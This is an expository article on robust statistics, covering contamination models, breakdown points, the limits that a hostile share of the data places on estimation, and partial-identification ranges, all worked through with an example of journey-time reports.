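# The "big world, small attacker" assumption in robust statistics

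## What robust statistics assumes about the attacker

Robust statistics studies how to learn about a process when some of the data are wrong. John Tukey and Peter Huber began the field in the 1960s, when it became clear that a few bad observations could ruin methods that were optimal on clean data. Bad observations have many sources. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mentions natural outliers in biological datasets and data poisoning, in which someone plants false records in the data used to train a machine-learning system. Nearly all the field's guarantees require the bad data to be a minority, usually a small one. "Big world, small attacker" describes this condition, though it is not an established term and has no known author.

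Suppose a learner wants to know how long a car journey takes on average, and collects 1,000 reports from drivers. Honest reports follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. One hostile party writes 50 of the 1,000 reports. If each gives a time of 10,000 minutes, the average rises to 528.5 minutes, but the false reports are easy to spot. If they instead give times of around 45 minutes, no single report looks odd, and the average still rises by about three quarters of a minute.

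The median, the value in the middle of the sorted reports, is much less affected. If all 50 hostile reports lie above the honest ones, the median falls near the 500th lowest of the 950 honest reports, about 0.66 minutes (40 seconds) above the true centre. Apart from random variation among the honest drivers, this is the most that 50 hostile reports can move the median, however large the lies are.

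### What the attacker may do

The uncorrupted data come from the honest process, P, which is the distribution the learner wants to know about. The attacker's share, ε, is the fraction of the data he controls (0.05 in the example), and the honest share is α = 1 − ε. The theory has several models of what he may do with his share.

The oldest is Huber contamination, which Huber introduced in 1964. Each data point comes from P with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it comes from some other distribution Q of the attacker's choice. The learner therefore receives draws from the mixture

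(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The attacker picks Q without seeing the honest sample, and he can only add reports, not delete them. The number he writes is random. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 reports, it averages 50 but could easily be 40 or 60, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the model puts no cap on it.

Strong contamination caps the number of points the attacker can corrupt but gives him much more freedom in corrupting them. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, the learner chooses a sample size n, n honest points are drawn, and the attacker inspects them all before replacing up to εn of them with whatever he likes. In the MIT lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) also assume that he knows the learner's algorithm and has unlimited computing power. They give "Huber contamination" as another name for this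 model, but the two models grant the attacker different powers. Being able to delete honest points lets him do more damage. In the journey example, he can replace the 50 fastest honest reports with 50 slow ones, which moves the median to what was the 550th report of the original 1,000. The median is then 1.26 minutes too high, nearly double the earlier error. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the general result that strong contamination can shift the median, or any other quantile, by at most ε in rank, plus sampling error.

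Another model lies between these two and uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time are 0.05 apart. In this model, the attacker may replace P with any distribution within ε of it, and the learner receives independent draws from the replacement. Huber contamination is a special case because, for any event A, the mixture's probability differs from P(A) by ε|Q(A) − P(A)|, which is at most ε.

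### What unlimited data cannot settle

The average fails in the journey example because it is a poor choice of estimator. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. The average has a breakdown point of zero, while the median's is one half. The breakdown point is a property of the estimator, so a learner can get a different one by choosing another estimator.

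Identifiability is a property of the problem. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine its value. If it is not identifiable, no method can recover it. The true centre of the journey times is not identifiable even at ε = 0.05. Suppose it could be either 30 minutes or 31.3, with a bell curve around each. Taking the higher curve at every point and rescaling the result so that its total probability is 1 gives a combined curve. An attacker with a 5% share of the reports can produce this combined curve whichever centre is true, by placing his reports where the false curve is higher than the true one. The learner sees the same distribution in both cases, however many reports come in. Diakonikolas and Kane use this kind of construction to prove that an error of order ε is unavoidable for a normal distribution, even under Huber contamination.

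The learner's safest answer is the midpoint of the two curves, which is off by 0.66 minutes (about 40 seconds) either way. Huber contamination can bias the median by at most the same amount. StatMathAppli's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives this maximum as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It also proves that no estimator that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case bias, which is why the two figures match.

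A bigger sample does not reduce the 40-second error either. The random error of an average of n honest reports is 10/√n minutes, which is about 3 minutes for ten reports, 20 seconds for a thousand, and under a second for a million, but the 40 seconds remain. This is why *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that no method is consistent in these models while the contaminated share stays above zero. A consistent method is one whose error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, complained that statisticians had paid too little attention to small samples, since 1% contamination means something different in a sample of ten, which will usually contain no bad observations, than in a sample of a thousand. The "big world" is therefore big only relative to the attacker.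 More honest data reduce his share of the sample if his output stays fixed, but not if it grows in proportion.

A small attacker share is not enough by itself to let the learner estimate the mean. The calculations above also assumed that honest journey times follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, 2% of drivers might truly get stuck for a week. If 2% of the reports then give a time of one week, the learner cannot tell whether they are honest. The average journey takes about 231 minutes if they are, and 30 minutes if the attacker wrote them, which is well within his 5%. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* makes explicit that with no assumption about P, the learner cannot estimate the mean to within any finite error, even from unlimited data. The University of Washington's lecture notes, *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), explain that without some structure in the clean data,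 nobody can tell whether the data in hand are the clean ones.

### Where the limit on size comes in

The limit usually appears in the definitions, where it is easy to miss. Diakonikolas and Kane include 0 < ε < 1/2 in their definition of strong contamination. Hopkins and colleagues do the same, and for most of their notes they restrict ε further to a small constant, such as 0.01. The definitions in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* formally allow any ε between 0 and 1, but the chapter's standard case is "a small constant fraction", again with 1% as the example. It also warns that almost every guarantee in the book needs ε below one half, because at one half the attacker can match every honest report with one of its own.

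That inequality combines two separate assumptions, that the attacker is a minority and that the learner knows an upper bound on the attacker's share. Either can hold without the other. A learner may be sure that most reports are honest without knowing whether 1% or 40% are hostile, or may know that 70% are hostile.

The contamination share matters even for the median, which anyone can compute without knowing it. Suppose the median of a very large set of journey reports is 30 minutes. Under Huber contamination with a share of 1%, the true centre is within about 8 seconds of that median. With a share of 40%, it may be nearly 10 minutes away. A learner who knows only that the attacker is a minority gets the same 30-minute estimate in both cases and cannot tell how accurate it is.

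Other methods cannot start without ε. In the problem statements in the University of Washington notes, the learner receives ε along with the data. The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, uses ε to decide how many to discard. The filtering algorithm that Hopkins and colleagues present for high-dimensional data also uses ε. An exercise in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives a partial way around this. If the learner knows a bound on the variance of honest data, he can trim both ends of the sample until the spread of what remains is plausible, and he gets an error of the usual order without knowing ε. If he knows neither a variance bound nor ε, no algorithm can match that error, whatever the sample size. The learner therefore needs to know something about either the honest data or the attacker.

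Huber's reason for expecting the share of bad data to be small was empirical. He wrote in 2009 that real data typically fit a model with a gross error rate between 0.01 and 0.1 better than they fit an exact bell curve. Standard tests of fit can barely detect deviations of the order of 1/√n, about 3% in a sample of 1,000. Huber proposed that statisticians find larger deviations through diagnostics and build them into the model, and use robust methods as a kind of insurance against smaller ones.

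This assumption is sensible for recording errors and faulty instruments, but it carries over badly to an opponent. The error rate in ordinary data is no evidence of how much data a determined attacker will write, and diagnostics detect only data that fit the assumed model poorly. An attacker who supplies nine tenths of the reports can give them a perfect bell shape around the wrong value, and the honest tenth will then look like the contamination.

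### The same mathematics with no attacker

Huber could reason this way because his theory started from accidental errors, not attackers. By his account, its founding example was a dispute about how to measure spread. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation. R. A. Fisher objected that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient for normal errors. Tukey later pointed out that the mean absolute deviation becomes the more efficient measure if a fraction ε of the errors comes from a bell curve three times as wide, for every ε between 0.002 (two observations in a thousand) and 0.5.

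On this second reading, ε measures how wrong the model is. The statistician assumes that the data come from a member of some family, such as the normal distributions, but they actually come from a distribution D outside the family, within total variation distance ε of a member P. Statisticians call this misspecification. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credited Huber's paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of an approximately valid parametric model. Huber later called one of his simplifying assumptions about the contamination a restriction on "Nature".

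A short argument connects the two readings, using a second characterisation of total variation distance. If two distributions are ε apart, we can generate draws in pairs, one from each distribution, so that the two draws differ with probability only ε. Such a pairing is called a coupling. For example, we can pair the fair coin and the 55% coin so that they show the same face 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time the fair coin shows tails and the 55% coin shows heads.

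A method's guarantee against strong contamination also covers the misspecified model. Suppose the method receives n independent draws Y₁, …, Yₙ from the misspecified D. We can couple each Yᵢ with a draw Xᵢ from the ideal P so that the two differ with probability at most ε. The data are then the same as if an attacker had read an honest sample X₁, …, Xₙ and replaced Xᵢ by Yᵢ wherever the two differ. This attacker would make at most εn replacements on average, and the probability of more than 2εn falls exponentially as εn grows. (With 1,000 reports and ε = 0.05, the average is at most 50, and more than 100 would be over seven standard deviations above it.) Except with that small probability, the method's guarantee against an attacker who can replace a share 2ε of the sample therefore applies.

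Hopkins and colleagues, who gave this proof, absorb the factor of 2 into the constants of their error bounds. This is harmless when ε is 0.01, but it would matter for large shares, because a method that tolerates up to 40% contamination would cover a model error of only 20%. A sharper count, left as an exercise in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, avoids this loss by showing that any share even slightly above ε is enough, given a large enough sample.

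The argument leaves one difference between the readings, which is what the learner should want to estimate. The guarantee concerns P, the ideal member of the family, not D, the distribution that produced the data. Suppose that snow stretches 5% of journeys to 300 minutes. A robust method will still give an estimate close to 30 minutes, while the true average is 43.5. An estimate of 30 is right if an attacker invented the snow, but leaving the snow out is a mistake if it is real and the learner is drawing up a timetable. The learner cannot tell from the data which case he is in.

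In the formal guarantees, though, attacker and nature can be swapped in either direction. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved a converse, that any method that handles a source distribution that is off by ε can be turned into one that handles strong contamination of the same share, using a polynomially larger sample. The definitions restrict only the amount of bad data, and neither proof depends on who or what moved the data away from P or on where the bad data landed.

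## The case that honest data must be the majority

An attacker who controls half the data can leave the learner with two explanations that fit equally well. Suppose honest journey times follow a bell curve centred on 30 minutes, and the attacker fills his half of the reports with draws from a bell curve of the same width centred on 60. The learner would receive the same even mixture if honest times were centred on 60 and the attacker had drawn his reports from the curve centred on 30. Hopkins and colleagues use this argument to prove that no algorithm can estimate the mean of an arbitrary distribution when the attacker controls half the data or more.

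Whatever method the learner uses, its answer depends only on the reports and perhaps on some random numbers, so it has the same probability distribution in both cases. For example, if the answer lands within 15 minutes of 30 with probability 90%, it lands within 15 minutes of 60 with probability at most 10%. In at least one of the two cases, the error is therefore 15 minutes or more at least half the time. More data or computing power would not reduce this error. If the rival were centred on 600 minutes instead of 60, the same reasoning would give an error of at least 285 minutes.

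With a larger share, the attacker can create more than one false group. If he controls 70% of the reports, he can put 30% around 60 minutes and another 30% around 90, making each group as large as the honest one. Any of the three groups could then be the honest one, which is why some methods for this setting return a short list of answers.

The attacker needs only a rival that the learner considers possible, and does not need to know P. But the learner must also take seriously the reverse explanation, in which the attacker has imitated P perfectly. The argument fails if the learner knows that no attacker could have done this.

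Prior beliefs do not remove the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the data than the other. Here both explanations give every report x the same density, ½p(x) + ½p′(x), where p and p′ are the densities of P and P′, so the ratio is 1 however many reports there are. A learner who begins at 3 to 1 in favour of "journeys take 30 minutes and the attacker writes 60s" over the reverse will end at 3 to 1. Those prior odds include his beliefs about attackers, for instance that they prefer to exaggerate delays, and if those beliefs are wrong, he cannot discover it from the data.

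If he knows that honest times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, he can still rule out a centre of 45. An honest half centred there would put at least 2% of all reports within half a minute of 45, but only about 1.3% are there. The data narrow the possibilities to two, but he can't use them to choose between those two.

### Which processes an attacker can make look alike

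At one half, the swap works for any pair of processes. Below one half, the attacker can confuse two processes only if they are close enough together, and the exact limit follows from the definition of total variation distance. Let δ be the distance between P and P′. Under Huber contamination, the attacker can make them indistinguishable if and only if

δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

This is enough because the attacker can use the same construction as for the centres of 30 and 31.3 minutes. He scales both honest curves down to the honest share, 1 − ε, and takes the outline that follows the higher of the two at every point. The original curves have an area of 1 − δ in common and each has a further δ of its own, so the area under the scaled outline is (1 − ε)(1 + δ). Whichever process is honest, its reports fill 1 − ε of this area, and the attacker must supply the remaining (1 − ε)δ. He can do this if that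 amount is no more than ε. He distributes any leftover reports in the same way in both cases.

If δ is above the limit, the learner can tell P from P′ by counting. Some event A, say "the journey took under 45 minutes", is more probable under P than under P′ by δ. If P is honest, A occurs in at least (1 − ε)P(A) of the data, even if the attacker never reports it. If P′ is honest, A occurs in at most (1 − ε)P′(A) + ε, even if the attacker always reports it. These ranges do not overlap when (1 − ε)δ exceeds ε, so with enough data the frequency of A identifies the honest distribution.

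When the attacker may replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε, the condition becomes δ ≤ 2ε. If it holds, the attacker can present the even mixture of P and P′, which is at distance δ/2 ≤ ε from each. Conversely, if some distribution is within ε of both, then P and P′ are within 2ε of each other by the triangle inequality. Strong contamination has the same limit apart from sampling error, because an attacker who replaces a fraction ε of the sample can change the frequency of any event by at most ε.

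Being able to delete honest data nearly doubles the difference between processes that a small attacker can hide. Suppose he controls a share ε = 0.1 of the data. Under Huber contamination, where he can only add data, he can make two processes indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most 0.11. Under total-variation corruption, where he can also delete honest data, the limit is 0.2. The advantage shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 1/2, both limits reach 1, the largest possible distance, so he can make any two processes indistinguishable.

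### How the error grows below one half

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ gives the probability below a point on the standard bell curve. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) and solving gives the largest gap that a Huber attacker can hide:

Δ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

This is exactly twice the worst-case bias that StatMathAppli gives for the median. For total-variation corruption, the same calculation gives Δ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

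| Attacker's share ε | Largest gap he can hide (Huber) | Worst bias of the median (Huber) | Largest gap he can hide (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 0.45 | 2.67 | 1.34 | 3.29 |
| 0.49 | 4.12 | 2.06 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

The figures are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of the journey times is 10 minutes. An attacker with 30% of the reports can make a true centre of 30 minutes indistinguishable from one of 41 minutes. With 49% of the reports, the attacker can make 30 minutes indistinguishable from 71.

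Every method has a worst-case error of at least half the gap, whether or not its estimates shift with the data, and the median achieves this minimum.

The loss is therefore gradual for most of the range. An attacker who writes 49% of the reports cannot move the median by much more than two standard deviations, and at 49.99% the limit is only about 3.5, because a bell curve has so little probability in its tails. The amount of data required, however, rises steeply. The University of Washington notes prove that the median of n reports misses by more than t standard deviations with probability at most 2exp(−2n(Φ(t) − 1/2 − ε)²), provided that t is above Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). By this formula, a learner who wants to be 95% sure that his error exceeds that threshold by no more than 0.2 standard deviations needs about 330 reports at ε = 0.1 and about 103,000 at ε = 0.49, while at ε = 1/2 no value of t meets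 the condition.

The pattern is different in an extreme case that Hopkins and colleagues consider, where every honest report is the same number. Two different numbers are then at distance 1, so an attacker who controls less than half of the reports cannot make one look like the other. The learner takes the majority value, which is exactly right when 49% of the reports are hostile but may be entirely wrong at 50%.

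Weaker assumptions make small attackers more dangerous. Suppose the only assumption is that the honest data have variance at most 1. An attacker with 1% of the data can take an honest process that always produces 0 and replace one report in a hundred with the value 10. An honest process with mean 0.1 and variance 0.99 could produce the same data. For bell curves, a Huber attacker of that size can hide a gap of only about 0.025. In Hopkins and colleagues' general version of this example, the unavoidable error is of order √ε, compared with order ε for bell curves.

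For some families of distributions, an honest majority is not enough to guarantee accurate estimates. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) gave an example in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, using a family that Ben-David and colleagues had used for a related result in 2023. A learner can estimate members of this family to any accuracy from clean data, but once an attacker may add points after seeing the honest sample, no learner can keep its error within a fixed multiple of the attacker's share. Their proof extends the swap from one rival to many. It compares one process with a random choice from a collection of distant rivals, and shows that no test can reliably tell the corrupted samples apart. They call the problem somewhat contrived, and it has little bearing on journey times.

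### Classification fails much earlier

In classification, where a learner predicts a label for each input, the tolerable share of hostile data can be far below one half. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied a setting in which each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who may choose both the input and its label. They proved that, for practically any class of rules the learner might use, no learner can guarantee an error below τ for every distribution of honest inputs if the attacker's share reaches τ/(1 + τ). For a target error of 10% the limit is about 9.1%, and for a target of 1% it is just under 1%.

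The reason is that the swap also works on a small part of the data. Suppose the learner predicts from the route whether a journey will be late, and two candidate rules disagree only about a route over a bridge. Of 1,000 honest reports, 100 concern the bridge, and all of them say "late". The attacker adds 100 reports of punctual bridge crossings. The learner now has 100 reports on each side, and would have the same data if crossings were always punctual and the attacker had invented the delays. Whichever label the learner chooses for the bridge, in one of these two cases it will be wrong for about 10% of honest journeys. The attacker wrote 100 of the 1,100 reports, or 9.1%.

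This is the Huber condition applied in reverse. The two honest processes differ on a fraction τ of the data, so their total variation distance is τ. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the data can make them indistinguishable once ε/(1 − ε) is at least τ. If he controls a third of the data, this ratio is 1/2, so he can do this for a question that covers half of all honest journeys.

An attacker gains this advantage by choosing where to lie. Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning from Noisy Examples* that learners can cope with random label flips at any rate below one half. If 40% of all labels flip at random, most reports about the bridge are still correct. Kearns and Li's limit also assumes the worst possible distribution of honest inputs. A learner who knows that bridge crossings make up only 0.1% of journeys loses very little by getting them wrong.

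### Breakdown points and the requirement behind them

Statisticians have usually expressed the one-half limit in terms of breakdown points. A dispute in 2005 showed how much this version of the limit depends on a condition that often goes unstated. Davies and Gather (2005) argued in *Breakdown and groups* that the limit comes from a symmetry requirement on estimators. *The Annals of Statistics* printed their paper with six replies, each titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

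Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in 1971. He had been using a linear approximation to study the effect of very small contaminations, and wanted to know how far from the ideal model the approximation was still useful. Hampel (2005) recalled that the simplest answer was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimator becomes infinite. As a rule of thumb, he found the approximation very accurate up to a quarter of that distance and still usable a little beyond half of it. In 1983, Donoho and Huber added a version for finite samples, which counts replaced observations and gives 1/n for the average of n observations.

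Davies and Gather's *Rejoinder* (2005) illustrates breakdown with 20 observations from a standard bell curve. The goal is to drag the median to 100 by moving one observation at a time about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still near zero, and the tenth takes it to about 100.

No estimator can do better than this if it is translation equivariant, meaning that adding c to every observation adds c to the estimate. Oja (2005) gives a simple proof. An attacker who can corrupt half of an even number of observations can either raise the first half by c or lower the second half by c. The first corrupted sample equals the second with c added to every value, so the two estimates differ by exactly c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more from the original estimate, and the attacker can make c as large as they like.

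Davies and Gather proved a general version for other symmetries, in which the ceiling can be lower than one half. For measures of spread, the ceiling is (1 − m)/2, where m is the largest share of the data at a single value. If 40% of drivers round their journey to exactly 30 minutes, stretching the data around that value leaves those reports unchanged, so the attacker needs only half of the remaining 60%, and the ceiling is 30%. The median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) reaches only 10% on such data, but Davies and Gather proposed a modified version that reaches the full 30%.

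The method also extends to bounded quantities, such as wind direction. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, count an estimator as broken when the data leave it without a well-defined answer. An attacker can cause this by turning a random half of the readings through 180 degrees. The resulting distribution looks the same when rotated by half a turn, so any estimator that rotates with the data would have to give a direction equal to its own opposite, which is impossible. A symmetry that returns to its starting point after k steps gives a ceiling of (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for the half turn.

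### Estimators that never break down

Without the symmetry requirement, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to achieve. An estimator that always returns "30 minutes" has one, since no data can move it. Davies and Gather gave a more interesting example in reply to a referee, who had suggested a problem in which he thought no consistent estimator could have a breakdown point above one third. The problem was to estimate the slope of a line through the origin when two thirds of the observations lie at x = 0 and carry no information about it. They took the ordinary least-squares estimate and cut it off at −n and n, where n is the sample size. The estimate is bounded for any given n, so it never breaks down. The bounds widen as the sample grows, so on clean data the estimate still converges to the true slope.

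Not all their examples are tricks. For an S-shaped growth curve, they gave an estimator that in general breaks down only when all but one of the observations are corrupt, while a standard high-breakdown method fails when about half are. They also pointed out that knowing the range of possible values in advance gives a breakdown point of 1. They knew of no proof of a ceiling below 1 for reasonable estimators that did not use equivariance.

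Several replies objected that such estimators satisfy the definition but defeat its purpose. Xuming He (2005) noted that the same cut-off can be applied to any location estimator, and wrote that his first reaction to a claimed breakdown point of 1 is to suspect a misuse of the notion. Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed counting an estimator as broken when its answer no longer carries information about the uncorrupted data. A single wild observation breaks the cut-off estimator by that standard, because it drives the answer to n or −n whatever the other observations are.

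Davies and Gather replied by adding a tiny multiple of the average sine of the observations to the estimate. The estimate then varies slightly with the clean data, and its breakdown point under Genton and Lucas's definition goes back up to 1. They also argued that breakdown should measure the size of an error. For example, German insurers must use life expectancies set by law. A fixed figure of 75 years for men contains no information about an insurer's own customers, but it does not ruin the insurer, whereas a fixed figure of 65 would.

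The swap argument is about whether the data can distinguish two possible values, and neither definition measures that. A learner who knows that the average journey takes between 20 and 70 minutes can answer 45 without reading any reports, never be wrong by more than 25 minutes, and claim a breakdown point of 1. But if half the reports are hostile, he still cannot tell 30 from 60. The swap argument assumes nothing about the estimator, so it applies to every estimator. (Econometricians have a separate "identification breakdown point", which describes the problem rather than the estimator.) Equivariance matters because it in effect treats every location as possible, which lets the attacker choose a rival value as far away as he likes. Prior knowledge of the range limits the error to the width of that range.

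### Hostile majorities that do not imitate

The swap also requires the attacker to produce a convincing rival to the good data. Tyler (2005) agreed with Davies and Gather that the common argument that nobody can separate good data from bad once more than half are bad makes sense only with a suitable symmetry. His example was redescending estimators, which give almost no weight to observations far from the current estimate. They in effect smooth the data into a curve and take the highest peak as the estimate. If the bad data are more spread out than the good, their peaks are lower, and the estimator still works even when they are the majority. If no two bad points resemble each other, it can tolerate 99% contamination.

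The same estimator can fail even when the corrupted data are a minority. In Tyler's simulated example, 80% of the data follow a standard bell curve and 20% form a tight cluster five standard deviations away. With a narrow smoothing window, the highest peak is at the cluster, so the estimate moves wherever the cluster moves. An attacker who knows the method would put the corrupted data in a tight cluster.

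Davies and Gather had made a similar point with the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ, where λ is large. Any equivariant estimator breaks down on this sample as λ grows. But if 1.5 + λ is changed to 1.51 + λ, the second group is no longer an exact copy of the first, and an equivariant estimator can search for the pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and stay with the original group. The median breaks down in both cases. They took this as evidence that the breakdown point is a more fragile concept than most statisticians suppose. As a practical parallel, they mentioned that it may be possible to find a few points close to a straight line even if 99% of the data are noise.

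Hampel thought that a pattern-seeking estimator of this kind would have a breakdown point of about 0.005. His original definition allowed small shifts in every observation as well as gross errors in a few, and shifts of 0.005 are presumably enough to make 1.50 and 1.51 equal. Rousseeuw (2005) was also unpersuaded. He wrote that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so a single type of sample on which every equivariant estimator fails is enough to prove the ceiling. The median fails on the inexact copy too, because moving each observation by at most some distance moves the median by no more than that distance.

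Rousseeuw's reading is right when the learner faces an opponent, because the opponent will choose the worst case if he can. In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather suggested a modified breakdown point for situations in which he cannot, calculated only over the kinds of contamination that the learner wants protection from. This breakdown point can exceed one half if those kinds exclude a second copy of the honest pattern. Davies and Gather illustrated this with the Cheshire cat's smile slowly disappearing into noise, where the smile remains detectable as long as the noise does not contain another smile.

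## Reporting a range of answers when the attacker's share is bounded

An attacker who controls half the data can leave the learner with two explanations and no way to choose between them, but he cannot make every explanation fit. Suppose a very large set of reports contains no journey under ten minutes. If the attacker could only add reports, honest journeys are never that short, even if he wrote 90% of the data. Econometricians have developed a method called partial identification that uses whatever the data still rule out.

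*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the idea back to studies of measurement error from the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers fix the assumptions they find credible and report every value that fits both those assumptions and the distribution of the data, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. These values form the identified set. Researchers can then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how much each shrinks the set.

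Manski and Horowitz (1995) applied this approach to robust statistics in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. The quantities that robust estimators are meant to estimate are not identified under the field's own assumptions, so Manski and Horowitz saw no clear reason to report a single estimate and thought it more natural to estimate the range.

### Ranges for a yes/no question

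Suppose a city asks drivers whether a new traffic scheme has shortened their journeys. Of every 100 answers, 90 are "yes", and the city knows that an attacker wrote at most 60 of the 100. At least 40 answers are then honest. Only 10 answers are "no", so at least 30 of those 40 must be "yes", and the honest "yes" rate is at least 75%.

This count assumes that the attacker only added answers. He may instead have overwritten 60 honest ones. The 30 honest "yes" answers survive, but all 60 drivers whose answers he overwrote may have said "no". In that case, only 30 of the 100 drivers said "yes", so the city can conclude only that the honest rate is at least 30%.

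The first case is Huber contamination, which Horowitz and Manski (1992) call contaminated sampling in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working paper that preceded their article. This case assumes that errors occur independently of what the honest answer would have been. The second case, which they call corrupted sampling, drops this assumption and gives the attacker the same power over probabilities as total-variation corruption.

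To derive the general formulas, let q be the observed "yes" rate, p the honest rate and r the attacker's own rate. Under contaminated sampling, q = (1 − ε)p + εr, and therefore p = (q − εr)/(1 − ε). The learner doesn't know r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting r to 1 gives the lowest possible p and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε).

Under corrupted sampling, the "yes" answers that survive from honest drivers make up at least q − ε of the total and at most q. The overwritten answers, a share ε, may all have been "no" or all have been "yes", which gives

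q − ε ≤ p ≤ q + ε.

In both cases the learner cuts the range off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski prove that every value inside these ranges is possible, so no method could narrow them without further information. They also prove that the ranges widen as ε grows, so a learner who knows only an upper bound on the attacker's share can use that bound as ε.

| Observed "yes" rate | Attacker's share, at most | Honest rate, contaminated sampling | Honest rate, corrupted sampling |
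|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89–100% | 80–100% |
| 90% | 60% | 75–100% | 30–100% |
| 70% | 60% | 25–100% | 10–100% |
| 50% | 30% | 29–71% | 20–80% |
| 50% | 60% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

In the last row, the city learns nothing. Both ranges run from 0 to 100% exactly when q lies between 1 − ε and ε. No such q exists if ε is below one half, so a minority attacker always leaves some information. If the attacker has a majority, the city learns something only when the answers are lopsided enough to put q outside that interval.

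The attacker can prevent that if he wants to. Suppose that 90% of honest drivers would say "yes" and that the attacker writes 60 of every 100 answers. The 40 honest answers are 36 "yes" and 4 "no". If he adds 14 "yes" and 46 "no", the total is 50 to 50, and the city's range is useless. An attacker with at least half the data can always do this, whatever the honest rate is. Ranges are therefore most useful against large attackers with some other aim. If the attacker wants the scheme to look popular and writes 60 "yes" answers, the total rises to 96% "yes", and the city's lower limit becomes (0.96 − 0.6)/0.4 = 90%, the true honest rate.

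The difference between 75% and 30% in the second row depends entirely on whether the attacker chose whom to silence. *Identification of Expected Outcomes in a Data Error Mixing Model* covers cases in between, where the average honest outcome among the corrupted records is within a known factor of the average among the rest. For example, if the silenced drivers were at least half as likely to say "yes" as the drivers whose answers survived, their rate was at least 37.5%, and the overall honest rate is at least 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 52.5%.

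### Averages and medians

The same reasoning gives a range for an average. Under contaminated sampling, the honest reports make up a share 1 − ε of the data, but the learner does not know which ones they are. Their average is lowest if they are the lowest 1 − ε of all reports, and highest if they are the highest. Suppose all reported journey times together follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. The honest mean then lies between 20.3 and 39.7 minutes with ε = 0.6, between 12.4 and 47.6 with ε = 0.9, and between 3.3 and 56.7 even with ε = 0.99. Horowitz and Manski show that the limits are finite for every ε below 1 as long as the observed distribution has a finite mean, even if journey times have no maximum.

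This is compatible with the result that, without assumptions about P, no learner can estimate the mean to within any finite error. Horowitz and Manski explain that the two results answer different questions. In robust statistics, the question is how far the worst attack could push an estimate, judged before any data arrive. An attacker who may write any number can push the average without limit. Partial identification finds the range of possible answers given the data that did arrive. In the earlier case, where 2% of reports give a time of one week and the attacker may have written 5%, the range runs from about 29 to 243 minutes. If the attacker had written larger numbers, the range would have been even wider, but the learner would have seen that it was wide.

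Corrupted sampling does require a limit on the outcomes, because the data contain no trace of the reports that the attacker destroyed. The lowest possible mean combines the lowest 1 − ε of the observed reports with a share ε at the smallest possible value, and the highest combines the highest 1 − ε with a share ε at the largest possible value. If every journey takes between 0 and 240 minutes, the bell-curve data with ε = 0.6 give a range of about 8 to 160 minutes. If journey times have no maximum, the range has no upper end for any ε above zero.

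For the median, the two kinds of sampling differ even more. Under contaminated sampling, the honest median lies between the observed quantiles at (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.6, these are the 20th and 80th percentiles, or about 21.6 and 38.4 minutes. These bounds exist for every ε below 1. Under corrupted sampling, where the attacker can delete honest data, the bounds are the quantiles at 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. Neither exists once ε exceeds one half, so the familiar limit of one half applies only in this case.

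For contaminated sampling, the swap argument produces a wide range of possible answers. If half of the reports cluster around 30 minutes and half around 600, and ε is one half, the honest median lies between 30 and 600. As before, knowing the shape of the honest curve would leave only the two centres as possible values.

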